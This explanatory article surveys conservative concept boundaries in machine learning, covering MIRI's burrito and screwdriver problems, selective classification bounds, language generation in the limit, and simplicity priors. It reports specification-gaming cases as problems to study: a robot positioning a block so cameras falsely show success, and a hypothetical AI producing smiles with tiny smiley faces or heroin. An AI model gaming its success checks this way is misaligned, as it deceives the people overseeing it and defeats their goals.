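# How narrow should a learned concept be? Conservative classifiers, their cost in usefulness, and simplicity priors

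## The problem: a concept neither too small nor too simple

In machine learning and AI safety research, a conservative concept is a learned category whose boundary stays close to the examples behind it. Such a concept is needed whenever a system learns a category from examples instead of a definition, because the system has to classify new cases and the examples don't settle how. If it draws the narrowest boundary that fits the examples, it accepts almost nothing new, which makes it safe but nearly useless. The simplest boundary that fits them lets it accept new cases freely, including some that its teachers would have rejected.

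The problem took its present form in 2016, in writings from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. By March, Eliezer Yudkowsky had written an early version of *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained technical subjects. In May, MIRI (2016) announced that half its team would spend most of their time, for at least a year, on aligning advanced machine learning systems with human values. In July, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, listed eight open problems. The fifth was how to train a classifier whose concepts are useful but exclude highly atypical cases.

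### The vocabulary of concept learning

An *instance* is one thing that a system has to classify, such as an object, a plan or a request. A concept picks out some instances and excludes the rest, so Mitchell (1997), in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, treats it as a function that returns yes or no for every possible instance. The learner sees the answers for a few instances, called training examples, which are positive if the answer is yes and negative if it is no. From these it has to produce a rule for classifying all the others. The *concept boundary* separates the instances the rule accepts from those it rejects. A *false positive* is an instance that the rule wrongly accepts, and a *false negative* is one that it wrongly rejects.

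Mitchell's example is a friend, Aldo, who enjoys his favourite water sport on some days and not on others. Six attributes (sky, air temperature, wind and so on) describe each day, which makes 96 possible kinds of day. Mitchell allows 973 rules, such as "sunny days with strong wind". The learner sees four days, and six of the 973 rules label all four correctly. These six are the *consistent rules*, which the literature calls the version space. Mitchell says that a learner can guarantee only that its rule fits the training examples. Anything more rests on the assumption that a rule which does well on a large enough set of examples will also do well on examples the learner has never seen.

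### Seven numbers and four rules

In Yudkowsky's illustration, one person has a category of numbers in mind, and another names numbers and asks whether they belong. The answer is yes for 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no for 4, 14 and 28. Yudkowsky lists four rules that fit these answers.

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | 7 | 9 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | no limit | yes | yes | yes |
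| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | yes | yes | no |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | no | no | no |

Every rule gets all seven answers right, so the answers give no reason to prefer any of them. But the rules give different answers for new numbers. The first accepts −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which have little in common with 3 and 19 except that they are odd. The fourth accepts only numbers the questioner had already tried. Further questions would eliminate some rules but leave many others. A "no" for 9 would eliminate the first two, but "all odd primes" and "odd primes below a million" would still fit, as would endless similar rules.

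The learner therefore needs some preference that does not come from the data. A common choice is a *simplicity prior*, which gives more probability to rules with shorter descriptions. It favours "all odd numbers". A learner that picks the *narrowest boundary*, the one that fits the examples and accepts as few instances as possible, ends up with the bare list of four. Yudkowsky wanted a boundary that is fairly simple and also accepts little, and he gives the two middle rules as examples in Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*. Which of the two is better depends on how one weighs simplicity against narrowness. A *conservative boundary* is one that its designers deliberately keep close to the known examples without requiring it to be the narrowest.

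A learner can also decline to choose. It can keep all four rules, answer where they agree, and abstain where they do not. *Coverage* is the share of new cases on which a system gives a verdict instead of abstaining, and it is the usual measure of how useful such a system remains. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write it as

Φ = E[g(X)],

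where g(x) is 1 if the system answers on instance x and 0 if it abstains, and the average runs over the distribution from which instances come. They count errors only among the cases that the system answers, so a system can often lower its error rate by answering less.

The number game shows a weakness of this measure. Fourteen of the whole numbers from 1 to 20 have no label yet. All four rules exclude the eight even ones, but they give conflicting answers on the six odd ones (1, 7, 9, 11, 15 and 17). Coverage is therefore 8/14, or 57 per cent. Because all eight of these classifications are negative, they are no use to a system meant to find or make new members of the category.

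### Burritos and screwdrivers

Unlike a wrong guess about odd numbers, a wrong guess in Yudkowsky's burrito problem can kill someone. An AI system is shown five burritos and five things that are not burritos, and must then make a burrito that is safe to eat. None of the ten examples is a poisoned burrito. A rule can separate the two groups without the clause "and not poisonous", and a preference for simple rules counts against adding it. The learned concept may then include an object that contains botulinum toxin but passes for a burrito in every other way.

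Showing the system a burrito with botulinum toxin in it and labeling it negative may not solve the problem. Yudkowsky argues that the system may then learn to exclude botulinum but still accept ricin, and that after a negative example with ricin it may still accept the radioactive isotope iodine-131. Whoever picks the negative examples would have to think of every way in which a burrito can be dangerous. Five wholesome burritos used as positive examples contain none of these poisons, nor any that the trainers have never heard of. Yudkowsky hopes that a boundary close to these five will exclude the poisons without anyone having to name them. The boundary must still admit more than those five exact arrangements of molecules, or the system could never make a sixth burrito.

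How much this achieves depends on what "close" means. Two burritos can look identical in photographs when only one is poisonous, so Yudkowsky wants the boundary drawn around the objects themselves, as the system models them, rather than around images of them. Even that may not be enough, because a lethal trace of toxin changes far fewer of a burrito's molecules than a different kind of bean does. Burritos have to count as close only when they are similar in the respects that matter to the person eating, and five good burritos give the system little information about which respects those are.

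A commenter on Yudkowsky's article asked whether a conservative concept is just a classifier that avoids false positives while remaining simple. Yudkowsky objected that every classifier is in some sense supposed to avoid false positives. He was concerned with training data that are ambiguous in ways the trainers do not know about. In the number game, all four rules fit all seven answers, so counting errors on those answers cannot show which rule is too broad.

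Taylor and colleagues posed the problem with 2,000 times as many positive examples as in the burrito problem, but both failures can still occur. Their system has to make screwdrivers after studying 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, in the simplest case as detailed 3D scans. The simplest concept that fits may well include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which could be cheaper and easier to produce than ones a person can use. The smallest concept that fits contains only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. Since the system cannot duplicate any of those to the precision of the scan (it may not have the exact shade of paint, for instance), it may report that it cannot make a screwdriver at all.

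The four authors wanted "a pretty average screwdriver", and concepts that are "neither maximally small nor maximally simple". This excludes both extremes but leaves open which concepts between them would qualify. They conceded that it was not clear to them what would count as a reasonable conservative concept, or even whether such concepts form a natural kind.

### Systems that act on the concept

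An overly wide concept does much less harm in a machine that only sorts. If the machine inspects the output of an ordinary tool factory, it will rarely encounter a tiny screwdriver, so the flaw in its concept will rarely matter. A system that makes things chooses its own instances, and its search for the cheapest or easiest thing that counts leads it to unusual ones. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general explanation: when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimises it will often set the others "to extreme values". In the screwdriver example, size is one of the variables the objective leaves out. Mitchell's assumption that success on the training examples carries over to new instances also becomes much weaker, because the system's own search determines what those instances are.

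Yudkowsky's more drastic illustration starts from a very early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of outcomes it should bring about. A powerful system that learned a simple concept of a smiling face could do best by turning all the matter within reach into microscopic smiley faces, since far more of those fit into the same material. If it learned a conservative concept instead, it might accept only the smiles of humans who feel pleasure. Yudkowsky called this closer to the intended goal but not a solution, and in his sketch the conservative system produces the smiles with existing drugs such as heroin.

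A commenter on Arbital's list of open problems relayed a small real example from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her team had trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot, and then to bring about whatever it recognised as success. The robot held the block so that it appeared to the cameras to be in the slot when it was far from it. As the commenter remembered it, the team fixed this by giving the robot data on its joint positions.

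Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted that any of this requires a special kind of concept. He suggested that the system should hold a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the object most likely to be one (Christiano, 2016). Yudkowsky was not sure that this would give the same result. If the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale, the object the system rates most likely to be a burrito might have no trace of staleness, making it more extreme than any real burrito.

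A few days later Christiano put the objection differently. Suppose there is a judge, a process people can actually run to determine whether something is a burrito. If the judge determines a learner's reward, and the learner can learn the concept "definitely a burrito", it will do well by making only definite burritos, and nobody has to build the caution in. Yudkowsky worried about poisons unknown to the judge's makers. Christiano thought the judge would probably need to be only modestly more powerful than the learner, and noted that a judge examining about one burrito in a hundred can use some fifty times the learner's resources on each. But he felt "hopeless" about the case without a judge, in which people just hope that the system extends the concept as they intended. His argument therefore removes the need for conservatism only where a good judge exists, and he regarded building one as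 a large research problem.

### Goals and prohibitions

When a system is meant to produce something, such as a burrito or a screwdriver, a *goal classifier* decides what counts as achieving the goal. Its dangerous error is the false positive, where it accepts a bad instance. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the July paper, gives the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether the cat is food. The robot could notice that the answer is unclear and pass the case to a person, which is called *referral*. Or it could assume that cats are not food, since underestimating how many things are food is safer than overestimating it. The announcement adds that it is unclear how to formalise this second kind of reasoning. In a talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), Jessica Taylor, the July paper's first author, said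 that a system with a conservative concept of a sandwich might reject some perfectly good sandwiches but would not make the riskier mistake of accepting toxic ones.

A *prohibition classifier* decides what is forbidden, so caution calls for a wide boundary rather than a narrow one. Suppose the same robot learns the concept "poison" from two examples, botulinum toxin and ricin, and refuses to cook with anything that falls inside it. The narrowest boundary contains only those two substances, so the robot could still put iodine-131 in the burrito. The dangerous error is a false negative, a harmful instance that the classifier misses. A wider boundary reduces this risk, but the robot will also refuse some harmless ingredients.

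## The narrowest boundary and how much it leaves out

The cooking robot needs a narrow concept of food and a wide concept of poison. It can get both by keeping every rule that fits its examples of each concept and answering only where those rules agree. If it leaves doubtful ingredients alone, it cooks only with things that every rule for "food" accepts and every rule for "poison" rejects. Its answers are never wrong if the true rule for each concept is among those it considers. However, it leaves some cases unanswered, and how many depends on the number of examples, the family of rules and the distribution of new cases.

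### Reliable and useful

Rivest and Sloan (1988) defined this way of learning in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. Their learner produces a program that can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The learner is *reliable* if the program never answers "yes" for a negative instance or "no" for a positive one. A program that always answers "I don't know" meets this requirement, so Rivest and Sloan also required the program to be *useful*: with probability at least 1 − δ, it may answer "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of naturally occurring cases. Designers can make δ and ε as small as they like by supplying more examples. Because δ applies only to usefulness, an unlucky set of examples can make the program answer "I don't know" too often but cannot make it give a wrong answer.

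Rivest and Sloan's example was a simplified version of the American tax rule for who counts as a dependent, which combines support, income, age, family relation and college attendance. A good program would classify ordinary relatives and answer "I don't know" for an orphaned great-great-great-granddaughter. Earlier results suggested that no efficient method could learn every formula of this kind from examples alone, so Rivest and Sloan had a teacher break the definition into pieces and teach one per lesson. For each piece, such as "my child or my parent", the learner keeps a list of all the formulas that fit the examples. In later lessons it uses an example only if, for every earlier piece, all the formulas on the list agree about that example. When the finished program answers "I don't know", the lists also show which piece is causing the doubt.

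El-Yaniv and Wiener returned to the idea in 2010, in a form that later authors call *perfect selective classification*. They asked how much coverage a system can have if it must never make a mistake.

The argument for zero error is short. Suppose that the true rule is on the learner's list and every training label is correct. The true rule then fits every example, so no amount of data can eliminate it. Wherever all the remaining rules agree, they agree with the true one. Mistakes are possible only in the *disagreement region* D, which contains every instance that some consistent rules accept and others reject, and there the system abstains. Its coverage is therefore

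Φ = 1 − P(D),

where P(D) is the probability that a new case falls in D.

No error-free system can do better. If a system answers "yes" for some instance in D, at least one rule consistent with the training examples rejects that instance. Had that rule been the true one, the training examples would have been the same and the system would have been wrong. This proof covers strategies that guarantee zero error whatever the distribution and whichever rule on the list is true. A strategy that guarantees zero error only with high probability might answer more often.

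The guarantee holds for any instance, however strange and whoever chose it, which makes it attractive for a system that searches for its own instances. But it depends on the list containing the true rule. In Yudkowsky's number game, all four rules exclude 2, so the system answers "no" for 2. That answer is wrong if the questioner had "all prime numbers" in mind, which also fits all seven answers. Adding this fifth rule to the list removes the mistake, but coverage of the unlabelled numbers up to 20 drops from 57 to 50 per cent. A learner that considers every possible rule can never answer on a new instance, because for each rule that accepts the instance there is another that differs only in rejecting it. The list therefore has to include the true rule while staying short enough for its rules to agree on some new instances. For "a burrito that is safe to eat", nobody knows how to draw up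 a list that is certain to include the true rule.

If some labels are wrong, or no rule on the list is perfect, there may be no consistent rules left. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) address this case in *Agnostic Selective Classification*. Balsubramani (2015) explains in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that their method keeps every rule whose training error is close to the lowest and answers only where these rules agree. With high probability, its error on the cases it answers is no higher than that of the best rule on the list. This guarantee is weaker because the method can repeat the best rule's mistakes.

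### How many examples certainty needs

For a finite list of rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

Φ ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where m is the number of training examples and N is the number of rules or the number of possible instances, whichever is smaller. The bound assumes that the training examples and the new cases come independently from the same distribution, but this can be any distribution.

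In Mitchell's water-sport example there are 96 kinds of day and 973 rules, so N is 96. With δ at 5 per cent, about 700 randomly chosen days guarantee a coverage of 90 per cent, so the learner that is never wrong may have no answer on up to a tenth of all days. For a learner that picks any consistent rule and always answers, El-Yaniv and Wiener give a bound from earlier work by Haussler. With the same probability, that learner's error after m days is at most (ln 973 + ln 20)/m, which is 1.4 per cent after 700 days.

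The gap widens as the list of rules grows, because the bound for certainty can depend on the number of rules itself, while the bound for ordinary accuracy depends only on its logarithm. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that the bound for certainty is nearly the best possible, using a family of rules that each accept exactly one instance. For example, suppose that exactly one of a thousand ingredients is poisonous. Each time the robot learns that an ingredient is harmless, it eliminates only one rule. Until it finds the poison, or only one ingredient is left, it remains unsure about every ingredient it has not seen.

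A system can apply the method without writing out its list. It can add each new case to the training examples, first labeled "yes" and then labeled "no", and check each time whether any rule fits all the examples. If some rule fits under each label, the system abstains. When the rules are straight-line boundaries, this takes two quick computations.

### A box around the examples

The effect of having many attributes is easiest to see with boxes. Suppose each instance is a point in a d-dimensional cube, with one dimension for each attribute, and every rule on the list accepts the points inside some box whose sides are parallel to the cube's. The learner sees n positive examples spread uniformly over the cube. The narrowest consistent boundary is the *bounding box*, which runs from the smallest to the largest observed value of each attribute. Every consistent rule accepts the points inside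 this box, but the rules disagree about points outside it because larger boxes also fit the examples. The coverage is therefore the probability that a new point falls inside the bounding box.

Take one attribute first. The n examples and the new point give n + 1 values, and each of them is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. The new point is at one of the two ends with probability 2/(n + 1), so it lies between the examples with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). If the attributes are independent, the probability that it does so on all d of them is

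((n − 1)/(n + 1))^d.

| Attributes | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 19,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 14% | 82% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2 in a billion | 14% | 90% |

With 100 examples, a new point has only a 2 per cent chance of falling outside their range on any given attribute. Over 1,000 attributes, even an ordinary point is almost certain to fall outside the range on at least one. The 10,000 screwdrivers of Taylor and colleagues would not help much if a scan contained 100,000 independent measurements, because the chance that the next screwdriver fell inside the box would again be two in a billion.

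The calculation doesn't require the values to be uniform, because it uses only their order. The result does depend on the attributes being independent. If they all rose and fell together, 100 examples would cover 98 per cent of new cases in any number of dimensions. Real objects fall between independence and perfect correlation. Longer screwdrivers, for example, tend to be thicker. Whatever the correlations, the box misses a new case with probability at most 2d/(n + 1), so 20,000 examples are enough for 90 per cent coverage with 1,000 attributes. It is harder to drop the assumptions that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples and that the true concept is a box.

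If the true concept isn't a box, the learner can also make the dangerous error of accepting things outside the concept. A box drawn around 10,000 screwdrivers accepts one that combines the thickest handle in the collection with the thinnest shaft. The "narrowest" rule is only the narrowest of those the learner can choose from. Other methods look for a minimum-volume set, the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the examples' distribution, and can exclude such combinations.

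The narrowest boundary compares well with other learners in worst-case accuracy. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, bounded its error for families in which the overlap of any two concepts is also in the family, as with boxes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the narrowest consistent concept has an error of at most a constant times (v + log(1/δ))/n. Here v is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of instances that the family's concepts can label in every possible way, which is 2d for boxes. For some distributions, no learner can beat this bound by more than a constant factor. All the narrowest concept's errors are false negatives, so where these assumptions hold, a goal classifier gets its safety with little or no loss of worst-case accuracy, though it still needs far more examples than attributes.

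### Families of rules that defeat certainty

For some infinite families of rules, more examples don't help. El-Yaniv and Wiener placed instances evenly along two arcs that bulge towards each other, positive on one arc and negative on the other. The rules were all the straight lines in the plane. Ordinary learning is easy in this case, because the VC dimension is 3 and any line through the gap classifies every instance correctly. But between any two neighbouring examples on an arc, some line that fits all the data cuts off the piece of arc between them. On each side, the lines that fit the data all agree only inside the polygon whose corners are the examples. This polygon touches the arc only at those corners, so coverage is exactly zero for any finite number of examples.

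Balsubramani attributes this to straight lines being a poor match for curved data. El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that, with straight boundaries, coverage tends to 100 per cent as m grows if the data come from a mixture of a fixed number of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters in d dimensions. The shortfall in their bound is proportional to (log m)^(d²)/m, which soon becomes small in two dimensions. In ten dimensions, ignoring constants, the bound guarantees nothing until m exceeds 10^280. Actual coverage may be much better, but the bound offers no assurance for data with many attributes.

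Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, found the same obstacle for points on a circle, where no finite number of labels is enough even if the learner can choose which cases to have labeled. They got further by letting the learner ask for a comparison of two cases, such as which of two patients looks healthier.

The *star number* separates families of rules in which a classifier can answer only when certain and still be useful from those in which some distributions prevent this. The star number s is the size of the largest set of instances for which the family has a rule whose label on any one instance can be changed, without changing the others, by switching to another rule in the family. For rules of the form "everything above some threshold", it is 2. For rules that accept at most one of N instances, it is N, because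 the family contains a rule that accepts none and, for each instance, a rule that accepts only that one.

Hanneke showed that after m examples the disagreement region has a probability of at most a constant times (s + log(1/δ))/m, for any distribution. In a long stream of T cases, where the system learns each label afterwards, it therefore abstains only about s log T times. If s is infinite, no such guarantee exists. When N instances from a star-shaped set are equally likely, each unseen instance has a consistent rule that changes its label alone, so coverage is at most m/N, which approaches zero as N grows. For a learner that always answers, an infinite s raises the worst-case error rate only from the order of 1/m to that of log(m)/m.

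Boxes have an infinite star number with two or more attributes. For example, many instances could lie on the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right of a square, while the true concept is a tiny box in the bottom left corner. For each instance on the diagonal, some box stretching from that corner includes it and none of the others. All unseen instances are therefore doubtful, even though they are all negative. If the concept is "food", the robot loses nothing by leaving them alone. If the concept is "poison", it refuses many harmless ingredients. The good coverage in the earlier calculation depended on a true concept that filled the cube.

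### Unfamiliar cases in the stream

The coverage bounds assume that all cases come from one distribution. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this assumption. Its learner sees T cases one after another. Each case either comes from the *natural distribution*, which produces ordinary, trusted cases, or is injected by an adversary, who can choose any case. The learner never finds out which cases were injected, but it sees the correct label after answering or abstaining. A wrong answer always counts as an error, while an abstention counts as one only if the case was natural. The true rule must be in the family, and even injected cases must have correct labels.

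If the learner knows the natural distribution, it can keep the expected total of both kinds of error to the order of v² log T. For a learner without that knowledge, Goel and colleagues could guarantee only a weaker bound of about √T errors, and only for some families, including boxes and families of VC dimension 1.

Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that the gap is real. They constructed a family of VC dimension 1 for which every learner that doesn't know the natural distribution makes on the order of √T errors. Their adversary divides the stream into about √T blocks. Each block draws its cases from a new group of about √T instances, exactly one of which is positive. One block, chosen at random, is natural, and the adversary injects all the others. Answering "no" to an unfamiliar instance is wrong about once in √T times. Abstaining is an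 error only if the block is the natural one, which also happens about once in √T times. Either choice therefore adds about 1/√T expected errors per round, and the answers in one block don't help in the next. A learner that knew the natural distribution would recognise the natural block at once.

Ignoring constants, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000 for a million cases. The difference shows how much it helps to know what ordinary cases look like. Edelman and Goel also gave the first guarantee of this kind for straight lines in the plane, with about T^(2/3) errors, or 10,000 in a million cases. The two arcs reduce error-free coverage to zero for these same rules, and the improvement comes from allowing a small share of wrong answers.

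### What a few errors buy

Balsubramani describes how steeply the number of abstentions can fall. Suppose an adversary picks every case, and the learner has a list of a million rules, including the true one, and sees the correct label each time. If it answers only when all remaining rules agree, each abstention eliminates at least one rule, and in the worst case it abstains 999,999 times.

If the learner is allowed one mistake, it can take a vote among the remaining rules and abstain only when more than 1,000 of them are in the minority. Otherwise it gives the majority's answer. The label that follows each abstention eliminates more than 1,000 rules, so with a million rules this can happen fewer than 1,000 times. If a majority answer is wrong, only the minority survives, which is at most 1,000 rules, and the learner goes back to answering only when all the remaining rules agree. The total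 number of abstentions is at most 2,000. In general, allowing k mistakes reduces the worst case for a list of H rules from H − 1 abstentions to (k + 1)H^(1/(k+1)), which is 300 for two mistakes and a million rules.

Which mistake a learner makes can matter more than how many it makes. Balsubramani's extreme case is a concept that contains exactly one of a huge number of instances. A learner that always answers "no" makes a single mistake, while a learner that must be certain may have to abstain on nearly everything. If the concept is "the key that opens this lock", the single mistake is a missed opportunity, but if it is "the poisonous ingredient", the learner has labeled the poison as safe.

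When cases come at random from a fixed distribution, a *risk-coverage curve* shows how risk, the share of errors among the cases the system answers, changes with coverage, the share of cases it answers. One end of the curve is the highest coverage possible with no errors, and the other is the lowest risk possible when the system answers everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener connected the ends with a simple strategy. The system picks any consistent rule and uses it wherever all the consistent rules agree. Where they disagree, it uses the chosen rule with probability α and abstains otherwise. If the rules agree on 80 per cent of cases and the chosen rule is wrong on a fifth of the rest, raising α from 0 to 1 raises coverage from 80 to 100 per cent and risk from 0 to 4 per cent.

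| Share of doubtful cases answered | Coverage | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 0% |
| half | 90% | 2.2% |
| all | 100% | 4% |

For a finite list F containing |F| rules, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the risk of this strategy satisfies

R ≤ [(1 − Φ₀/Φ)/(1 − Φ₀)] × (ln |F| + ln(2/δ))/m,

where Φ₀ is the coverage that the system is sure to reach without errors. The factor in square brackets rises from 0 to 1 as coverage goes from Φ₀ to 100 per cent, and the rest is essentially the usual bound for a learner that always answers.

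A better system would first answer the doubtful cases it is most likely to get right, rather than choosing among them at random. A common method for straight-line classifiers abstains on cases close to the line. El-Yaniv and Wiener improved its curve by letting it abstain only where the consistent rules disagreed.

They also proved that no strategy can entirely avoid the trade-off between answering more cases and making fewer errors. For boxes with 1,000 attributes and 1,000 examples, their result implies that there is a distribution on which every system that answers more than about 87.5 per cent of cases has at least a 5 per cent chance of getting at least 12.5 per cent of its answers wrong. The curve shows which combinations are possible, but the right choice depends on the application, which is why El-Yaniv and Wiener called the question of the right criterion ill-defined.

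### Making instances instead of judging them

A system that makes burritos only has to keep finding new examples of the concept, not classify every possible burrito. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) showed that this is a much easier task. In the paper's model, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, and the learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its members one at a time, eventually revealing every member. After each example, the learner must produce a string it hasn't yet seen. It can check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list, but it sees no negative examples and nobody tells it whether its own strings are valid.

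Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that a learner in this setting often cannot *identify* K, that is, eventually settle on the right language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the learner can always *generate* from K in the limit, meaning that after some finite time, every string it produces is new and valid.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes the algorithm. After n examples, the learner discards every language that lacks one of them. From the rest it forms a chain in which each language contains the next. It then produces a new string from the last language in the chain that is among the first n on the original list. Languages listed before the target language K that don't contain all of K are eventually discarded, since each lacks some string that the adversary will reveal. Once they are gone, K is in the chain. Every language after K in the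 chain is a subset of K, so its strings are valid.

This guarantee is weaker than the one Rivest and Sloan required. The learner may produce invalid strings for a long time, and it can never determine when it has produced its last one. If the list of languages is finite, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for the learner to produce only valid strings from then on. Once it has seen more examples than there are strings in the largest finite overlap among the languages, all the languages consistent with those examples must share infinitely many strings, and the learner can produce only strings they share. This method again relies on agreement among all consistent rules, but uses it to generate strings.

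The algorithm gives up breadth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noted that it may produce strings from ever "thinner" parts of the true set K. In a simplified version of one of their examples, the candidates are the set of all integers and, for every integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. If the smallest number revealed so far is −5, the learner can safely produce anything above −5, but −6 may be wrong because K may start at −5. If the learner never goes below the smallest number it has seen, and K is the set of all integers, then at every step it leaves out infinitely many valid numbers.

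*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that this loss is unavoidable for most interesting lists. The paper requires the set of strings that the learner can produce to match the unseen part of K exactly, with a probability that approaches 1 as random examples from K accumulate. This is impossible for every list from which a learner cannot identify K in the limit. The theorem assumes that one can always compute whether the trained generator can produce a given string, which is true of any system that writes one token at a time, as today's language models do. The proof uses the idea that if a generator had exactly the right range, one could identify K by comparing that range with each language on the list.

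Allowing a generator to miss finitely many strings makes the task no easier, at least if the generator's range eventually stops changing. Negative examples, however, remove the obstacle for every countable list. In the integer example, the learner can assume that K contains all integers until it sees a negative example. Once it knows that −5 is in K and −6 is not, it can identify K. The burrito problem also supplies negative examples, but only for the dangers that somebody thought of.

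Exact breadth is a strict standard. Later work, begun by Kleinberg and Wei, ranks the strings by preference and measures what share of the top-ranked strings in K the generator eventually produces. Some generators that eventually stop making errors reach a share of one half. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal the other half first.

*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, May 2026) adds deadlines, so the string with rank i counts only if the learner produces it by time D(i). For some lists, every generator that eventually stops making errors scores zero under this rule, however late the deadlines are. The adversary can reveal strings from only a small part of K for so long that a cautious learner stays inside that part and misses the deadlines for the rest.

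A randomised algorithm can again reach a score of one half if the generator never stops making errors but the share of invalid outputs falls towards zero. This requires the deadline for rank i, D(i), to grow faster than in proportion to i. Ganju and colleagues found that when D(i) is i², the share of invalid outputs must fall more slowly than 1/√t. Constants aside, that means more than 1,000 invalid strings among the first million.

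## Why a preference for simple rules stretches the boundary

The cautious learner abstains wherever the rules that fit its data disagree. A learner with a simplicity prior can answer every case, even if it considers every rule it can state, but its answers about unfamiliar cases may depend only on which rule is shorter.

### The price of an exception

Fix a language for stating rules, and let K(h) be the length in bits of the shortest description of rule h. The simplicity prior gives h the weight

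w(h) = 2^(−K(h)).

If no complete description is also the beginning of a longer one, these weights add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Each extra bit halves a rule's weight. When the labels are always correct, a training example either eliminates a rule or leaves its weight unchanged. The odds favoring the shorter of two consistent rules therefore stay at their prior value, 2 to the power of the difference in length in bits.

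In the number game on Arbital, the rule "odd numbers from 3 to 19" has two limits, while "all odd numbers" has none. If the two limits take ten bits to state, the learner prefers "all odd numbers" by 1,024 to 1, both before and after it receives the seven answers. A "no" for 21 would eliminate "all odd numbers", but the shortest remaining rule might then be "odd numbers below 20", which adds only one of the limits and still includes −1.

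The burrito problem works the same way. Suppose plain "burrito" is the shortest rule that separates the five burritos from the five other objects. Suppose also that a clause excluding one named poison adds 20 bits, and a general clause excluding everything poisonous adds 50. These figures are invented, and real ones would depend on the language. The trainers then show the learner poisoned burritos labelled "no", each with a different poison.

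| Poisons shown so far | Shortest rule that fits | Probability that the rule should accept the next poison |
|---|---|---|
| none | burrito | 99.9999% |
| botulinum | burrito without botulinum | 99.9999% |
| botulinum, ricin | burrito without botulinum or ricin | 99.9% |
| botulinum, ricin, iodine-131 | burrito with nothing poisonous in it | 0.1% |

The first poisoned burrito, which contains botulinum, eliminates the plain rule, so the learner has to add a 20-bit exception. Excluding ricin would take another 20 bits, and no example yet requires it. The learner therefore classifies ricin burritos as confidently as it classified botulinum ones before the trainers corrected it. The list of exceptions becomes longer than the general clause only with the third poison, when it reaches 60 bits.

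So a learner with a simplicity prior can learn "not poisonous" from examples, provided its language can express the concept briefly. If the general clause took 200 bits, the trainers would need examples of more than ten different poisons. Yudkowsky's worry applies most strongly to dangers that have no short description in common, because each needs its own negative example.

More examples of good burritos don't help, because every rule in the table accepts them and the rules' probabilities stay the same. This assumes the learner takes only the labels as evidence and ignores how the examples were chosen.

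Unreliable labels further increase the evidence needed to learn an exception. If one label in a hundred is wrong, a "no" label on a burrito with botulinum only shifts the odds against the plain rule by a factor of 99 (6.6 bits), instead of eliminating it. If the exception adds 20 bits to the rule, the learner needs four such examples before the longer rule becomes more probable. Until then, the learner treats the "no" labels as probable mistakes.

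### Variables that a short rule leaves out

Including a variable in a rule takes bits, so short rules include few of them. Russell's warning that ignored variables drift to extremes therefore applies especially to the rules that a simplicity prior favours. A variable drifts only if changing it improves something the system optimises, such as cost. A system that minimises cost would tend to make tiny screwdrivers if its rule ignored size, because a screwdriver a tenth as long, with the same proportions, needs only a thousandth of the steel. If size affected nothing the system optimises, it could just as well stay ordinary.

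Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because it was sorting the photographs by brightness. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier learned to recognise types of bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, which varied with the day the slides were made. A rule based on brightness is much simpler to describe than one based on the shape of a tank, and the training set had no Soviet tank on a cloudy day to contradict it.

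The same thing happens when each object is represented as a point in space, with one dimension per measurement. The simplest way to separate two groups of points is often a plane. The region on each side of a plane is unlimited, so everything on the positive side counts as a screwdriver, however far it is from any screwdriver the learner has seen.

Bounding the region in every direction can take many bits. With 1,000 measurements, a single limit such as "longer than 5 centimetres" takes about 20 bits, 10 to pick out the measurement and 10 to give the value. A box with a lower and an upper limit on every measurement needs 2,000 values, or about 20,000 bits. A language with a compact phrase for "close to average in every respect" could do it in fewer bits, but the rule must still restrict every measurement, because it accepts any value of a measurement it leaves out.

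Many classifiers also give higher confidence to points farther from the plane, so a search for the object with the highest confidence leads arbitrarily far from the examples. Labelling the strange objects it finds helps only partly. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016 that neural networks remained vulnerable to new adversarial examples (inputs that cause a classifier to make mistakes) even after training on many correctly labelled ones.

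### An imitator that can't rule out simple behaviour

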